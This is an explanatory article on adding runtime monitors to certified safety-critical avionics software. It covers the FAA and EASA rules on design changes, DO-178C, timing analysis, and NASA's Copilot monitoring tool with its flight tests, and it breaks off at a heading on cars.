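# Adding runtime monitors to a certified safety-critical system: re-certification, and why timing guarantees do not simply add up

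## Certification, runtime monitors and deadlines

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. Aircraft, cars and medical devices all contain such systems, and many of them need a regulator's approval before they enter service. The approval rests on evidence about one particular design. A runtime monitor is software or hardware that watches a system while it runs, checks it against a stated property, and reports or acts on a violation. Adding a monitor to an approved system (the host system) may well make it safer, but it also changes the approved design and often the system's timing. Repeating the approval work after such a change is called re-certification, and engineers disagree about how much of that work is necessary.

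Civil aviation is a good place to see what is at stake, since its rules are public and unusually explicit.

### What an approval covers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The US rule, *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR), requires an applicant to submit the type design, which is the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, along with the test reports and computations that show it meets the requirements. The certificate includes operating limitations as well as the type design. So the FAA approves a fixed configuration, used within stated limits, based on specific evidence. Once an applicant has shown that a part conforms to its drawings, nobody may alter that part before the FAA tests it unless the FAA agrees.

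The type design includes software. In guidance from 2013, since replaced, the FAA counted some software development records as part of it. A later change is "minor" if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Nearly every other change is "major". A software monitor adds no weight, so its classification depends on how it affects reliability and operational characteristics.

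### One in a billion

The FAA's guidance for large airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their effect and calls for worse failures to be rarer. Developers of airborne software usually seek approval by following DO-178C, a standard with a parallel scale of five levels, A to E. Holloway and Graydon's history of the standard, *Explicate '78* (2018), explains that the level depends on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. The previous edition already paired these letters with severities, and Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) lists the pairings in full.

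| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries; much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
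| Minor | Some discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure in the top row comes from some rough arithmetic for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours as the ceiling for systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions, and shared the allowance out equally:

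10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA does not treat it as an accident-rate goal and will not accept the number alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

Nobody can test for long enough to confirm such a number, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Under Part 21, the flights that check whether an aircraft's equipment is reliable must total at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. For software, *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Butler and Finelli showing that testing alone cannot verify reliability at this level.

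Regulators therefore look at how developers built and checked the software, an approach the FAA calls development assurance. DO-178C turns this approach into a list of objectives, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level and to produce records showing that they did. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 26 at level D. Level E has none. Some objectives concern the finished product. For example, the compiled code must meet its requirements and be compatible with the computer it will run on. Others concern the process, such as controlling changes.

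In a preliminary sort of the 71 level A objectives, Holloway classed only 21 as direct evidence that the software is correct, 36 as bearing on how much confidence that evidence deserves, and 14 as context. A change to an approved system can therefore leave the software correct and still undermine the reasons for believing so. A monitor that shares the target computer could easily weaken the evidence for the objective about that computer, which applies even at level D, because the monitor changes the conditions under which the developers tested the code.

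### Specifications, traces and verdicts

Runtime verification generates monitors from formal specifications and uses them to check actual executions. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* gives the standard definition, in which a monitor decides whether an execution trace τ satisfies a specification φ. The specification is written in a logic, and the trace records the states the system passed through.

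Writing φ is harder than it sounds. In Goodloe's example of a self-driving car, "Do not hit a pedestrian" is too vague for a monitor to check. "Maintain five metres' distance from any object in the vehicle's path" is precise enough, but it may not be what the safety expert meant.

Runtime monitoring is usually contrasted with model checking, which explores every possible execution of a model of the system in advance. A monitor observes the real system and needs no such model, but it gives up completeness, as Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) put it in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*. It checks only the executions that occur, and generally only the beginning of each.

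A monitor sometimes cannot tell whether a property holds, because it has seen only the beginning of the system's execution. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) therefore allows three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the property "no error ever occurs", a single error makes the verdict permanently false. Until then, the verdict stays inconclusive unless the monitor has other knowledge of the system, because an error could still occur. For "every command eventually gets a reply", even a long wait does not make the verdict false, because the reply could still arrive. If the property instead requires a reply within 50 milliseconds, the monitor can return false as soon as that time passes without one.

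### Inserting probes or sampling from outside

A monitor can get its trace through instrumentation or sampling. In instrumentation, engineers insert probes into the host's code or hardware so that the host emits an event whenever something of interest happens. In sampling, the monitor reads the host's variables from outside at intervals, for instance through shared memory, without changing the host's code.

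Instrumentation gives the better view of the program but also changes it. Pike and colleagues warn that probes in the source code can alter the program's control flow and timing, perhaps unpredictably. Goodloe adds that the overhead may affect the host's task schedule, and that regulatory guidelines may then require re-certification of the host.

Sampling avoids all that, but the samples can differ from what the host actually did. Pike and colleagues give the example of a variable that should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1 forever. If the program correctly produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 but the monitor samples too late to catch the second 0, it reads 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If the program wrongly produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 but the monitor reads the first 1 twice, it gets 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and misses the violation.

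The problem shrinks if the host and the monitor share a clock and run on a fixed schedule. A bad sequence of samples then always means a fault in the program, the monitor or their synchronisation. The monitor can still miss violations, because a program that has slipped off its schedule may hold the right values when the monitor samples them. A sampling monitor therefore depends on knowledge of the host's timing. It is outside the host's code but may still run on the host's processor, where it takes processor time.

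### Tasks and deadlines

Control software consists of tasks, pieces of work that the processor runs repeatedly. A run is released when it becomes ready to start, and a task's period is the time between one release and the next. Its deadline is the time by which each run must finish. Its worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a run takes when nothing interrupts it. Its response time is the time from release to completion, including waiting and interruption. Interference is the delay that one task causes another through a shared processor, cache, bus or memory.

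In this example, a processor always runs the most urgent task that is ready. A steering task has a period of 20 milliseconds, a deadline 15 milliseconds after each release, and a WCET of 6 milliseconds. A more urgent sensor task has a period of 10 milliseconds and a WCET of 3 milliseconds. When both become ready at time 0, the sensor task runs from 0 to 3 milliseconds and the steering task from 3 to 9. The steering task's response time is therefore 9 milliseconds, including 3 milliseconds of interference from the sensor task, and it meets its deadline with 6 milliseconds to spare.

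Now somebody adds a monitor, more urgent than either task, that runs for 2 milliseconds in every 10. The monitor runs from 0 to 2, the sensor task from 2 to 5, and the steering task from 5 to 10, with 1 millisecond of work left. At that moment the other two become ready again and hold the processor until 15. The steering task finishes at 16 and misses its deadline. A 2-millisecond monitor has added 7 milliseconds to its response time, on a processor that is still idle a fifth of the time, and the steering task's own WCET has not changed at all. (A sensible designer might make the monitor the least urgent task. That protects the steering, but then the monitor is the one that waits.)

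Engineers would like timing to be both composable and compositional. Timing is composable if a component's timing stays the same when engineers add other components. It is compositional if they can compute a sound bound for the whole system from separate bounds on its parts. Timing in the steering example is not composable, because the response time rose from 9 to 16 milliseconds, but it is compositional, because engineers can compute the 16 from the periods, urgencies and WCETs of the separate tasks. This calculation assumes that 6 milliseconds is still a true bound once the monitor is using the same cache and memory.

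### Why operators want monitors anyway

Certified systems have failed in service. Pike and colleagues describe a Boeing 777, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, whose autopilot violently changed the aircraft's pitch and speed shortly after take-off from Perth in August 2005. One accelerometer had failed earlier, and the software had switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the software switched back to the first accelerometer, which nobody had repaired because the software had never reported its failure. In October 2008, the autopilot's fault-management software on an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, did not catch a fault in the same kind of unit. The aircraft pitched down and lost about 200 metres in 20 seconds, and several people went to hospital.

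The broken accelerometer is what the FAA calls a latent failure, one that stays undetected until something else goes wrong. If a catastrophe needs two failures, and the chance that the latent one is already present is 1 in 1,000, the other component may fail at most about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ gives the required 10⁻⁹. The chance that the latent failure is present is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the time it can go unnoticed. A monitor therefore cuts that chance in proportion if it catches the failure within one flight, when a maintenance check might take months to find it. For this reason, the FAA prefers failure monitoring to periodic checks where monitoring is practical and reliable.

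But monitors can also fail. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in itself, normally classified as major, and wants applicants to assess nuisance alerts too.

Goodloe is also interested in monitors because they might keep a learned component (one whose behaviour comes from training on data) safe even though nobody can assure it by conventional means. Existing guidance such as DO-178C relies on predictable behaviour, which learned components do not offer.

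### Three views of the approval

Views differ on what a regulator should require of an operator who adds a monitor to an approved system. One view is that the existing approval still holds if the monitor is separate and samples the host without changing its code, as monitors written in the Copilot language do. A stricter view is that adding any monitor reopens the approval, and that only a change impact analysis, which determines what existing evidence a change invalidates, can show how much of the approval still holds. Others argue that the evidence a monitor gathers in operation should count towards certification as part of an assurance case, an explicit argument linking safety claims to the evidence for them.

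Much of the disagreement is about facts. Can engineers bound the timing of the monitor and the host separately and then combine the results, and does this method still work with caches and multiple processor cores? If not, would a partition (a protected share of memory and processor time) or a separate computer make the two independent again? Someone also has to establish that the monitor can be trusted, because its own specification or code may be wrong. If the host contains a learned component, can a monitor support approval at all, and can it detect trouble early enough for a backup to take over?

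## The view that a separate monitor leaves the existing approval standing

The case for leaving an approval in place is easiest to make when nobody has changed the approved code. Reviewers have read that code, testers have run it, and engineers have traced it to its requirements. If a monitor only reads the program's variables, and runs only when the processor would otherwise be idle, this evidence still applies to the software in the aircraft. The monitor needs its own checks, but the approved program's behavior and timing stay the same.

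Lee Pike, Alwyn Goodloe and their colleagues at the software company Galois, the National Institute of Aerospace and NASA set out to build monitors of this kind with their tool Copilot (unrelated to the AI assistants of that name). *Copilot 3* (Perez, Dedden and Goodloe, 2020) traces the tool to a NASA contract from September 2008. The work began with a survey of existing monitoring tools, most of which did not suit avionics, could not guarantee that deadlines would be met, or needed extensive instrumentation of the host.

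The group's claims about approvals have been more cautious than this view. In their first paper on Copilot, in 2010, Pike and colleagues wrote that they could not claim to remove the need for re-certification. They argued that re-certification might be less onerous because sampling is more modular than putting probes in the host's source code.

### The FaCTS constraints

That paper set out four constraints for any monitor of a system with hard deadlines. In 2011 the group reworded them and gave them the acronym FaCTS, for functionality, certifiability, timing, and SWaP (size, weight and power).

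| Constraint | 2010 wording | FaCTS wording |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The monitor cannot change what the host does unless it observes a failure | The monitor cannot change what the host does unless the host has violated a specification |
| Certifiability | The monitor must minimise the difficulty of re-validating the host | The monitor must not make re-certification of the host onerous |
| Timing (called "schedulability" in 2010) | The monitor cannot alter the host's schedule | The monitor must not interfere with the host's timing |
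| Size, weight and power | The monitor must minimise the extra load | The monitor must not exhaust what the host can spare |

On certifiability, both versions aim to make repeated approval work cheaper, and both accept that some of it will happen. Perez and colleagues later stated a stronger aim, that a monitor should not affect the host in a way that requires any re-certification. They present this as a design goal in a short history of the project and offer no separate argument for it. They also say that there are no plans to take Copilot through the FAA's qualification process, so the project would not show whether the FAA agrees.

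Read literally, the timing constraint requires composable timing, where the host's timing stays exactly as it was. But the method that Pike and colleagues give for meeting it provides only compositional timing, because it puts a fixed upper bound on the monitor's execution time and then calculates the monitor's effect on the whole system. A monitor that delays a steering task by two milliseconds, with every deadline still met, passes this calculation but violates the literal constraint. The old timing evidence still holds if the host's timing has not changed, but after even a known change, somebody has to redo the timing analysis and show the regulator the result.

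The functionality constraint allows a monitor to change the host's behaviour only after it finds a violation. This exception hardly matters for a monitor that only writes to a log. But if the monitor can switch off an engine or hand control to a backup, the constraint depends on the specification being correct, because a false alarm would change the behaviour of a host that was working properly.

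### From streams to C code

An engineer using Copilot writes a specification made of streams. A stream is an endless sequence of values of one type, one for each cycle of the monitor. Some streams hold the values that the monitor samples from a named variable in the host, and the engineer defines the others by calculation. Two operators deal with time. The first, `++`, delays a stream by putting a fixed list of values in front of it, and the second, `drop`, skips a given number of values. The compiler rejects any specification that would need a value from the future.

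Pike and colleagues use an engine controller as an example. If the temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds, the fuel injector should not be running. The monitor samples every 0.1 seconds. Slightly simplified, the specification is:

```
temps  = [500, 500, 500] ++ temp
rising = drop 2 temps > temps + 2.3
trigger "over_temp_rise" (rising && running) []
```

Here `temp` and `running` are variables in the host. The stream `temps` is the temperature delayed by three cycles, and `drop 2 temps` is the same stream moved forward by two. If T(n) is the temperature sampled in cycle n, then from cycle 3 onwards the second line tests whether

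T(n − 1) > T(n − 3) + 2.3

The two readings are 0.2 seconds apart, as required. The three 500s stand for the engine's maximum temperature and keep the monitor from triggering until there are enough real readings. In the last line, the monitor calls the function `over_temp_rise` whenever the temperature has jumped and the injector is running. The host's engineers write that function, which might sound an alarm or cut the fuel.

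Pike and colleagues tested the monitor with a temperature that starts at 1.1 and grows by 30 per cent before each cycle. In cycle 6 it reaches 6.90, up from 4.08 two cycles earlier, the first two-cycle rise of more than 2.3 degrees. The alarm goes off one cycle later, in cycle 7, because of how the specification uses past temperature readings. But the specification uses the current value of `running`, so the alarm does not go off if the injector stops within that tenth of a second.

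Even a three-line monitor is easy to get wrong. The version in Pike and colleagues' 2011 report has its trigger condition reversed, so it would have raised the alarm whenever the engine was behaving properly.

Copilot turns the specification into a C function called `step`, which the host system calls once per cycle. In the version that Perez and colleagues describe, `step` does four things:

1. It copies the external variables.
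2. It checks every trigger condition and calls the function for each one that is true.
3. It writes new values into the buffers that hold delayed streams.
4. It moves the position markers in those buffers forward by one.

The monitor copies the variables in the first step because another task may interrupt it. Without the copies, a variable could change halfway through a cycle, and the monitor would use two different values for the same reading.

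Copilot fixes the size of every buffer when it compiles the specification, so the monitor never allocates more memory while it runs. Its running time is also meant to be constant. In the 2012 version, the generated code had only one path, so its worst-case execution time (WCET) was the same as its normal execution time. This is an advantage because the WCET of ordinary software with many branches is hard to bound. Code from newer versions has branches, since `step` calls a trigger function only when its condition is true. Engineers therefore have to add the running time of their own trigger functions to the bound, including the alarm function, which runs when something else has already gone wrong.

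### A place in the schedule

This is called time-triggered monitoring, because the passage of time starts each check. In event-triggered monitoring, a probe in the host starts a check when an event occurs. Time-triggered monitors are much easier to schedule, because engineers know in advance when each one will run.

In the 2010 design, host and monitor share a clock that advances in ticks. Tasks take turns in a fixed order, and each runs to completion without interruption. Every tick must be long enough for all the work scheduled in it, even in the worst case. Copilot's compiler spreads the monitor's work over several ticks so that none becomes too long.

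The steering example from the previous section shows why this helps. Without a monitor, the steering task finished at 9 milliseconds and the processor was idle from 13 to 20. Adding a 2-millisecond monitor with the highest priority made the steering task miss its deadline. If the monitor instead runs once every 20 milliseconds, from 14 to 16, the steering task still finishes at 9, but the monitor checks the system half as often.

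This is the best version of the argument that the old timing evidence remains valid, but it holds only if the host keeps to a fixed timetable with gaps. For other hosts, Pike and colleagues also allow the monitor to run as a single high-priority task. That brings back the problem in the steering example, and somebody has to recalculate the host's response times.

Even a monitor that runs in the idle slot, from 14 to 16 milliseconds, may push the steering task's data out of the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor. The steering task will then run more slowly in the next cycle, although the timetable is unchanged. In 2010 Pike and colleagues, who had by then run Copilot's monitors on two small microcontrollers, acknowledged that a cache can break the timing guarantees.

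Sánchez and colleagues cite findings that removing probes from real-time software, which should make it faster, can cause a set of tasks to miss deadlines because the pattern of cache misses changes. Tests run with probes in place may therefore not show whether the software will meet its deadlines once the probes are removed for service. This is an argument against instrumentation, but it also complicates other approaches, because the direction of a timing change is not always predictable.

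### What a shared clock rules out

Sampling at the wrong moments can make a monitor reject a correct run or accept a faulty one, as the pattern 0, 1, 1 showed earlier. Pike and colleagues write this pattern as (0;1;1)*, where the asterisk means that the block repeats any number of times. They call a wrongly rejected run a "false negative" and a wrongly accepted run a "false positive", the reverse of how people who work with alarms usually use these terms. When the group says that a shared clock and a fixed schedule rule out false negatives, they mean that the monitor will not raise false alarms about a correct host, not that it will catch every violation.

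Suppose the host writes a new value to a variable every 10 milliseconds, and the monitor reads the variable 5 milliseconds after each write. The monitor then reads every value exactly once. If the host correctly writes 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the monitor gets the same sequence, so a bad sequence always means there is a real fault somewhere.

Suppose a fault makes the host deviate from its schedule. The host writes 0 at 0 milliseconds and 1 at 10, as it should, but then writes 0 at 17 and 1 at 22. The real sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, which breaks the pattern. The monitor reads 0 at 5, 1 at 15 and 1 at 25, so it misses the second 0 and accepts the run. The guarantee depends on the host keeping to its schedule, which a faulty host may not do.

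For an approved system, a missed violation is arguably a better error than a false alarm. A missed violation leaves the host no worse off than it would be without the monitor, whereas a false alarm could distract a crew or trigger a shutdown. But if an operator wants credit for the monitor, for instance by arguing that it makes a hazard less likely, somebody has to show that missed violations are rare.

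Goodloe wrote in 2016 that the group relied on scheduling analysis and experiment to ensure that it sampled often enough. This had worked very well on real-time operating systems with predictable scheduling, but the group could not make strong claims on less specialised systems.

Sampling also ties the specification to the schedule. In the engine example, "two values earlier" means 0.2 seconds only because a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. If a later update changes the cycle to 0.05 seconds, the same specification checks for a rise within 0.1 seconds, and the code gives no warning. So a monitor that doesn't affect the host's existing approval can still complicate the next change to the host.

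### Test flights

Pike and colleagues tested Copilot in flight in two case studies, both on small Edge 540 aircraft. The first concerned pitot tubes, which measure the air pressure used to calculate airspeed. Investigators have linked pitot tubes to numerous accidents, including the loss of an Air France A330 in 2009.

The team attached five pitot tubes to the wings and connected them to four microcontrollers. Each microcontroller had one tube to itself, and all four shared the fifth. The team used four microcontrollers to tolerate one Byzantine fault, in which a component sends different information to different recipients. A monitor on each microcontroller sampled the pressure variables sixteen times a second and sent the values to the other three monitors, which passed them on. Each monitor then had three copies of every other monitor's readings and took a majority vote. After a further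 round of averaging, it took the median of five values as the final result.

In five flights, the team made one monitor send random, inconsistent values to the others, and blocked some of the tubes with a cap and adhesive tape. With one or two tubes blocked, the three healthy monitors still settled on closely matching values and masked the faults. With three of the five blocked, they still agreed, but on a wrong value.

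The second study monitored MAVLink, a protocol that small aircraft and ground stations use to exchange messages. The group looked for "ghost packets", stretches of data that look like a valid message but are part of one or more other messages. If the radio link drops out and then recovers, the receiver could mistake a ghost packet for a command. The monitor found 32 ghost packets in about 660 megabytes of logs from several months of ground tests. The team also ran MAVLink monitors live on three flights. These monitors reconstructed the aircraft's path and revealed a period when its GPS receiver had lost tracking.

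| | Pitot tubes | MAVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Where the monitor ran | On the same microcontrollers as the monitored program | On a separate board |
| What started each check | A timer interrupt | Each new byte of data |
| Specification | About 200 lines | About 300 lines, plus 350 lines of hand-written C |
| Generated C code | Nearly 4,000 lines | About 2,500 lines |
| Measured delay to the host | None reported | None reported |

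These flights show that useful monitors can take only a few hundred lines of code and work on cheap hardware, but they are weak evidence about approvals. The pitot system was a purpose-built test rig, so it had no approval to preserve. Its monitors ran from a timer interrupt, which takes the processor away from whatever is running, much like the most urgent task in the steering example. Pike and colleagues noted that such monitors have to finish quickly or the host may miss other interrupts. The MAVLink monitor had its own processor, so it took no time from the autopilot's.

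The group did not put the question to safety officials for its early flights either. Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024), in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, recall that the group never argued to these officials that its monitors reduced any hazard from the hazard analysis. The monitors flew as research equipment.

That changed when NASA engineers asked whether Copilot could protect drones from unsafe mode changes or from coming too close to other aircraft. NASA would class such monitors as critical flight software, and its software safety officials would have to review and approve them even though they were separate from the host. The group adopted NASA's software engineering rules to pass the review.

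Many newer monitors read messages instead of memory. NASA's Core Flight System is a software framework in which separate applications exchange data over a shared channel. A Copilot monitor can run as another application that subscribes to the messages it needs, copies their contents into its own variables and calls `step`. Perez and colleagues used this arrangement with ICAROUS, NASA software that helps drones avoid other traffic. One of their monitors checks that ICAROUS takes over only if it detected a traffic conflict a few samples earlier.

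This requires no change to the host's code, which fits the view. But some Copilot monitors now run a cycle whenever new data arrives, rather than on a fixed schedule. The argument against false alarms assumed that the host and monitor follow the same clock, so it does not automatically hold when messages may arrive late or not at all.

### The missing non-interference theorem

Supporting this view requires a proof that adding the monitor does not harm the host. In 2016, Goodloe described the ideal proof as a non-interference theorem together with a certificate for each combination of host and monitor. The monitoring tool would produce the certificate, which would prove that the combination satisfies the theorem.

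Such a theorem would have to cover more than processor time. Goodloe's list of possible harms includes changes to timing and scheduling, and instrumentation that changes what the host computes. It also includes interference between monitors. If several detect violations at once and each starts its own recovery procedure, the procedures may conflict, even if each is safe by itself.

Goodloe said the group had not yet developed a general theory of non-interference. It had made design choices that should reduce interference, such as sampling and running monitors in partitions that the operating system keeps separate. These choices are good reasons to expect little interference, but telling a regulator how much there is would require an analysis of the particular system.

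The group does not appear to have published a general theorem since then. Its strongest later result is a method for proving automatically that a monitor's C code behaves as its specification requires, which Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) present in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. They used it on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

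The team offered the proof to justify flying those monitors in the same vehicle as the rest of the software. It also offered tests and measurements indicating that the monitors used a bounded amount of time and memory and would not crash. A timing analysis of the drone needs the bound on the monitors' time as input, but someone still has to combine that bound with the drone's other tasks and check every deadline.

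## The view that any added monitor reopens the approval

A regulator approves an aircraft as one design. Adding a monitor changes that design even if the host system's code stays the same, and whoever wants the change has to show that it does no harm. Leaving the code unchanged helps to show this, but it doesn't prove that the host can safely share time, memory and data with the monitor.

Aviation authorities take roughly this view, but it does not necessarily mean certifying the whole aircraft again. The word "re-certification" is confusing because people use it both for a complete new investigation of the product and for a study of what changed, followed by new evidence for the affected parts only. The second can be a small job by comparison.

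### How far a change reopens an approval

US rules require complete re-certification for some changes. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, an applicant needs a new certificate if the FAA finds that a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation of the product. A software monitor is very unlikely to meet that threshold.

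eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* sets milder rules for lesser changes. An applicant for a major change must supply data, show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the requirements, and sign a statement saying so. For a minor change, the FAA can accept a method of approval that lets the applicant proceed before submitting any data. Minor changes must still meet the requirements, but they get less supervision.

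The phrase about affected areas comes from the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, a 2012 amendment that narrowed the rules. Applicants previously had to show that the "changed product" met the requirements, and the agency acknowledged that this wording might demand too much. The amendment was meant to have applicants evaluate a proposed change and its effect, rather than the whole product again.

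The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, distinguishes four classes of change in a report on security, AIA (2022). Combined with the US rules, they look like this:

| Class of change | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| Minor | Show compliance by a method the FAA accepts, possibly before submitting data |
| Major, not significant | Submit data and show that the change and affected areas comply; older versions of the requirements may be enough |
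| Major, significant | The same, but normally against the requirements in force on the application date |
| Substantial | Apply for a new type certificate |

A change is automatically significant if the assumptions used to certify the product no longer hold. This rule refers to the product as a whole, and one processor's spare time is a small part of an aircraft. Adding a monitor may therefore not be a significant change, even if it breaks an assumption such as that nothing else runs on the steering computer. If a change is significant, areas that the FAA finds unaffected can still stay under the older requirements.

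### Where a monitor would fall

The US definition of a minor change depends on whether its effect is "appreciable", which leaves a lot to judgement. European guidance is more specific. *21.A.90A Scope*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), treats a change to the executable code of Level A or B software as major if a failure would have at least a major effect. It exempts changes that only adjust a parameter within a range already verified.

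The term "executable code" matters because engineers can change the host's executable code without editing its source code. If they build the monitor and host into a single program, the host's variables and functions may move to new addresses. Building the monitor as a separate program avoids this. But EASA also counts a change as major if it introduces or affects a function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous, so adding a monitor that shares a processor with such a function could well be a major change.

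The monitor's data connection can also affect the classification. EASA considers a change major if it could give an intruder access to aircraft systems and create an unsafe condition that needs mitigation. One of its examples is software that opens a network port and listens on it. A new one-way link from a tightly controlled part of the network to a more open part is an exception, provided the applicant has verified that no known attack can reverse it. So a monitor that runs on a separate computer and only receives data through such a link could reasonably be classified as a minor change on security grounds.

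Monitors that act on what they find face a stricter test. Since 2020, US law has required makers of large airliners to disclose "safety critical information", which includes the design and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. The FAA's draft policy *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information* proposed that a change that materially alters this information cannot be classified as minor. The proposal would probably cover a monitor that can switch an airliner from its autopilot to a backup, but not one that only writes to a log.

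### Reusing software that already has approval

Aircraft makers routinely reuse approved software, and DO-178C has a section on it. The FAA sets out the steps in advisory circular AC 20-115D. The applicant first reviews the software's service history and resolves any problems that could affect safety, then checks that the software's level is high enough for the new installation. If it is, and the software needs no modification, the original approval may serve as the basis for the new one. If the software needs modification, the applicant carries out a change impact analysis to find out what the modification affects and what verification to repeat.

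This seems to favour operators who leave the host's code alone. But an earlier FAA order, *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003), attached conditions to reusing software from older systems. When an applicant reinstalled an unmodified system, the original evidence was enough only if the system had the same use as before, no added functionality and no trouble in service. It is debatable whether a monitored steering computer has added functionality, because the steering program does what it always did but the computer now does more.

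The 2003 order also recognised that a change can affect components that were not themselves modified. Analyses of control flow, data flow, memory usage and timing identify these components, so a monitor can affect a host through timing alone. Affected but unmodified components get lighter treatment than modified ones. Engineers may not have to remeasure how much of their internal code the tests exercise, but they do have to test their connections to other components and retest the affected functions against their requirements.

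ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, uses similar categories. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, engineers label each element "unmodified and unaffected", "affected", "modified" or "new". The monitor is new. Those who believe the approval still stands after a separate monitor is added are in effect labelling the host "unmodified and unaffected". A regulator can accept a comparison of files as evidence that the host is unmodified, but showing that it is unaffected requires an analysis.

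### One monitor and ten analyses

Chapter 11 of the 2003 order lists ten analyses for a change impact analysis to cover where they apply, and notes that some products will need additional ones. The steering example shows what these analyses involve.

Suppose the steering computer controls an aircraft's nosewheel. As before, the sensor task runs for 3 milliseconds in every 10, and the steering task runs for 6 in every 20. The monitor uses the idle slot from 14 to 16 milliseconds. The monitor is a separate program that reads the host's variables and sends fault codes to a maintenance log. The processor's memory protection stops it from writing to the host's memory.

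| Analysis | What the monitor changes | Does the host's existing evidence survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability (requirements, design, code and tests) | Adds its own requirements, code and tests | Yes, but the monitor needs its own evidence, and some host tests need rerunning |
| Memory margin | Adds code and fixed-size buffers | As an input; engineers recalculate the total |
| Timing margin | Uses idle time and may disturb the cache | No; engineers repeat the analysis |
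| Data flow | Reads some host variables | Mostly; engineers add the new connections |
| Control flow | Adds an entry to the schedule | Mostly; engineers recheck the scheduler |
| Input and output | Sends fault codes over a data bus | As an input; engineers recalculate the bus load |
| Development environment and process | Adds a tool that generates the monitor's code | Yes, if nobody rebuilds the host |
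| Operational characteristics | Nothing, since it only writes to a log | Yes |
| Certification maintenance requirements (compulsory periodic checks) | Nothing, unless the operator wants to drop a check | Yes |
| Partitioning | Needs permission to read the host's memory | Only after engineers check that it cannot write there |

Most of the evidence about the steering program remains valid, including its code reviews and the links from requirements to tests. The evidence about the computer as a shared resource has to be recalculated or checked.

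The FAA order also gave examples of when a change could harm safety. These included a memory or input/output margin below 5 per cent, and a timing margin that was below 10 per cent or unpredictable. Another was having to redo more than half of the coverage analysis for the data and control connections between components.

The steering computer appears to pass the timing test easily. The processor was idle 40 per cent of the time before the change and 30 per cent after it. The steering task still finishes at 9 milliseconds, well before its 15-millisecond deadline.

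But suppose the monitor pushes the steering task's data out of the cache, and the task's WCET rises from 6 to 7.6 milliseconds. The steering task starts at 3 milliseconds and still has 0.6 milliseconds of work left at 10, when the sensor task interrupts it. It resumes at 13 and finishes at 13.6, which leaves 1.4 of the 15 milliseconds, a margin of about 9 per cent. One task's execution time rose by roughly a quarter, and this used up most of the slack.

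The 10 per cent figure can also mislead if engineers measure only how often the processor is idle. In the earlier example where the monitor had the highest priority, the steering task missed its deadline even though the processor was idle 20 per cent of the time, twice the suggested margin. The order's timing analysis would have caught this because it also covers task scheduling and competition for shared resources.

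How easily a monitor can be approved depends heavily on what the operator wants from it, and monitors that nobody relies on are the easiest to approve. If the monitor alerts the pilots, it changes the cockpit warnings and perhaps the crew's procedures and workload, all of which the order lists as possible safety concerns. If the operator wants to stop a periodic check because the monitor now looks for the same fault, the maintenance requirements also need new analysis.

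### What replaced the 2003 order

The FAA cancelled Order 8110.49 on 29 March 2018. The order's replacement, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), left out chapters 5 to 16, including the one on change impact analysis. The agency said it had either dropped those topics or covered them in two circulars, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69.

AC 20-115D tells applicants to carry out a change impact analysis and do whatever verification it indicates. The details are in AC 00-69, FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which the FAA still listed as active in August 2026. This circular offers "best practices" and disclaims being guidance. It lists eight things that a change may affect:

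- the software level
- the development or verification environment
- the software processes
- the tools
- the processor, other hardware and interfaces
- configuration data, especially settings that turn functions on or off
- the software's interfaces, inputs and outputs
- requirements, design, architecture and code, including parts that the change affects without modifying them

EASA published the same list with its European counterpart to AC 20-115D, *AMC 20-115D* (2017).

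Timing and memory margins no longer have separate entries, and the percentages are gone. A monitor that slows its host now falls under the last item, which covers changes that affect code without modifying it. The 2018 order still mentions timing analysis as an example of the evidence that FAA reviewers may sample, and multicore processors have their own guidance, AC 20-193. But applicants now have to decide what margin is large enough and defend their choice, whereas the old order gave them a number to start from.

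### Cars

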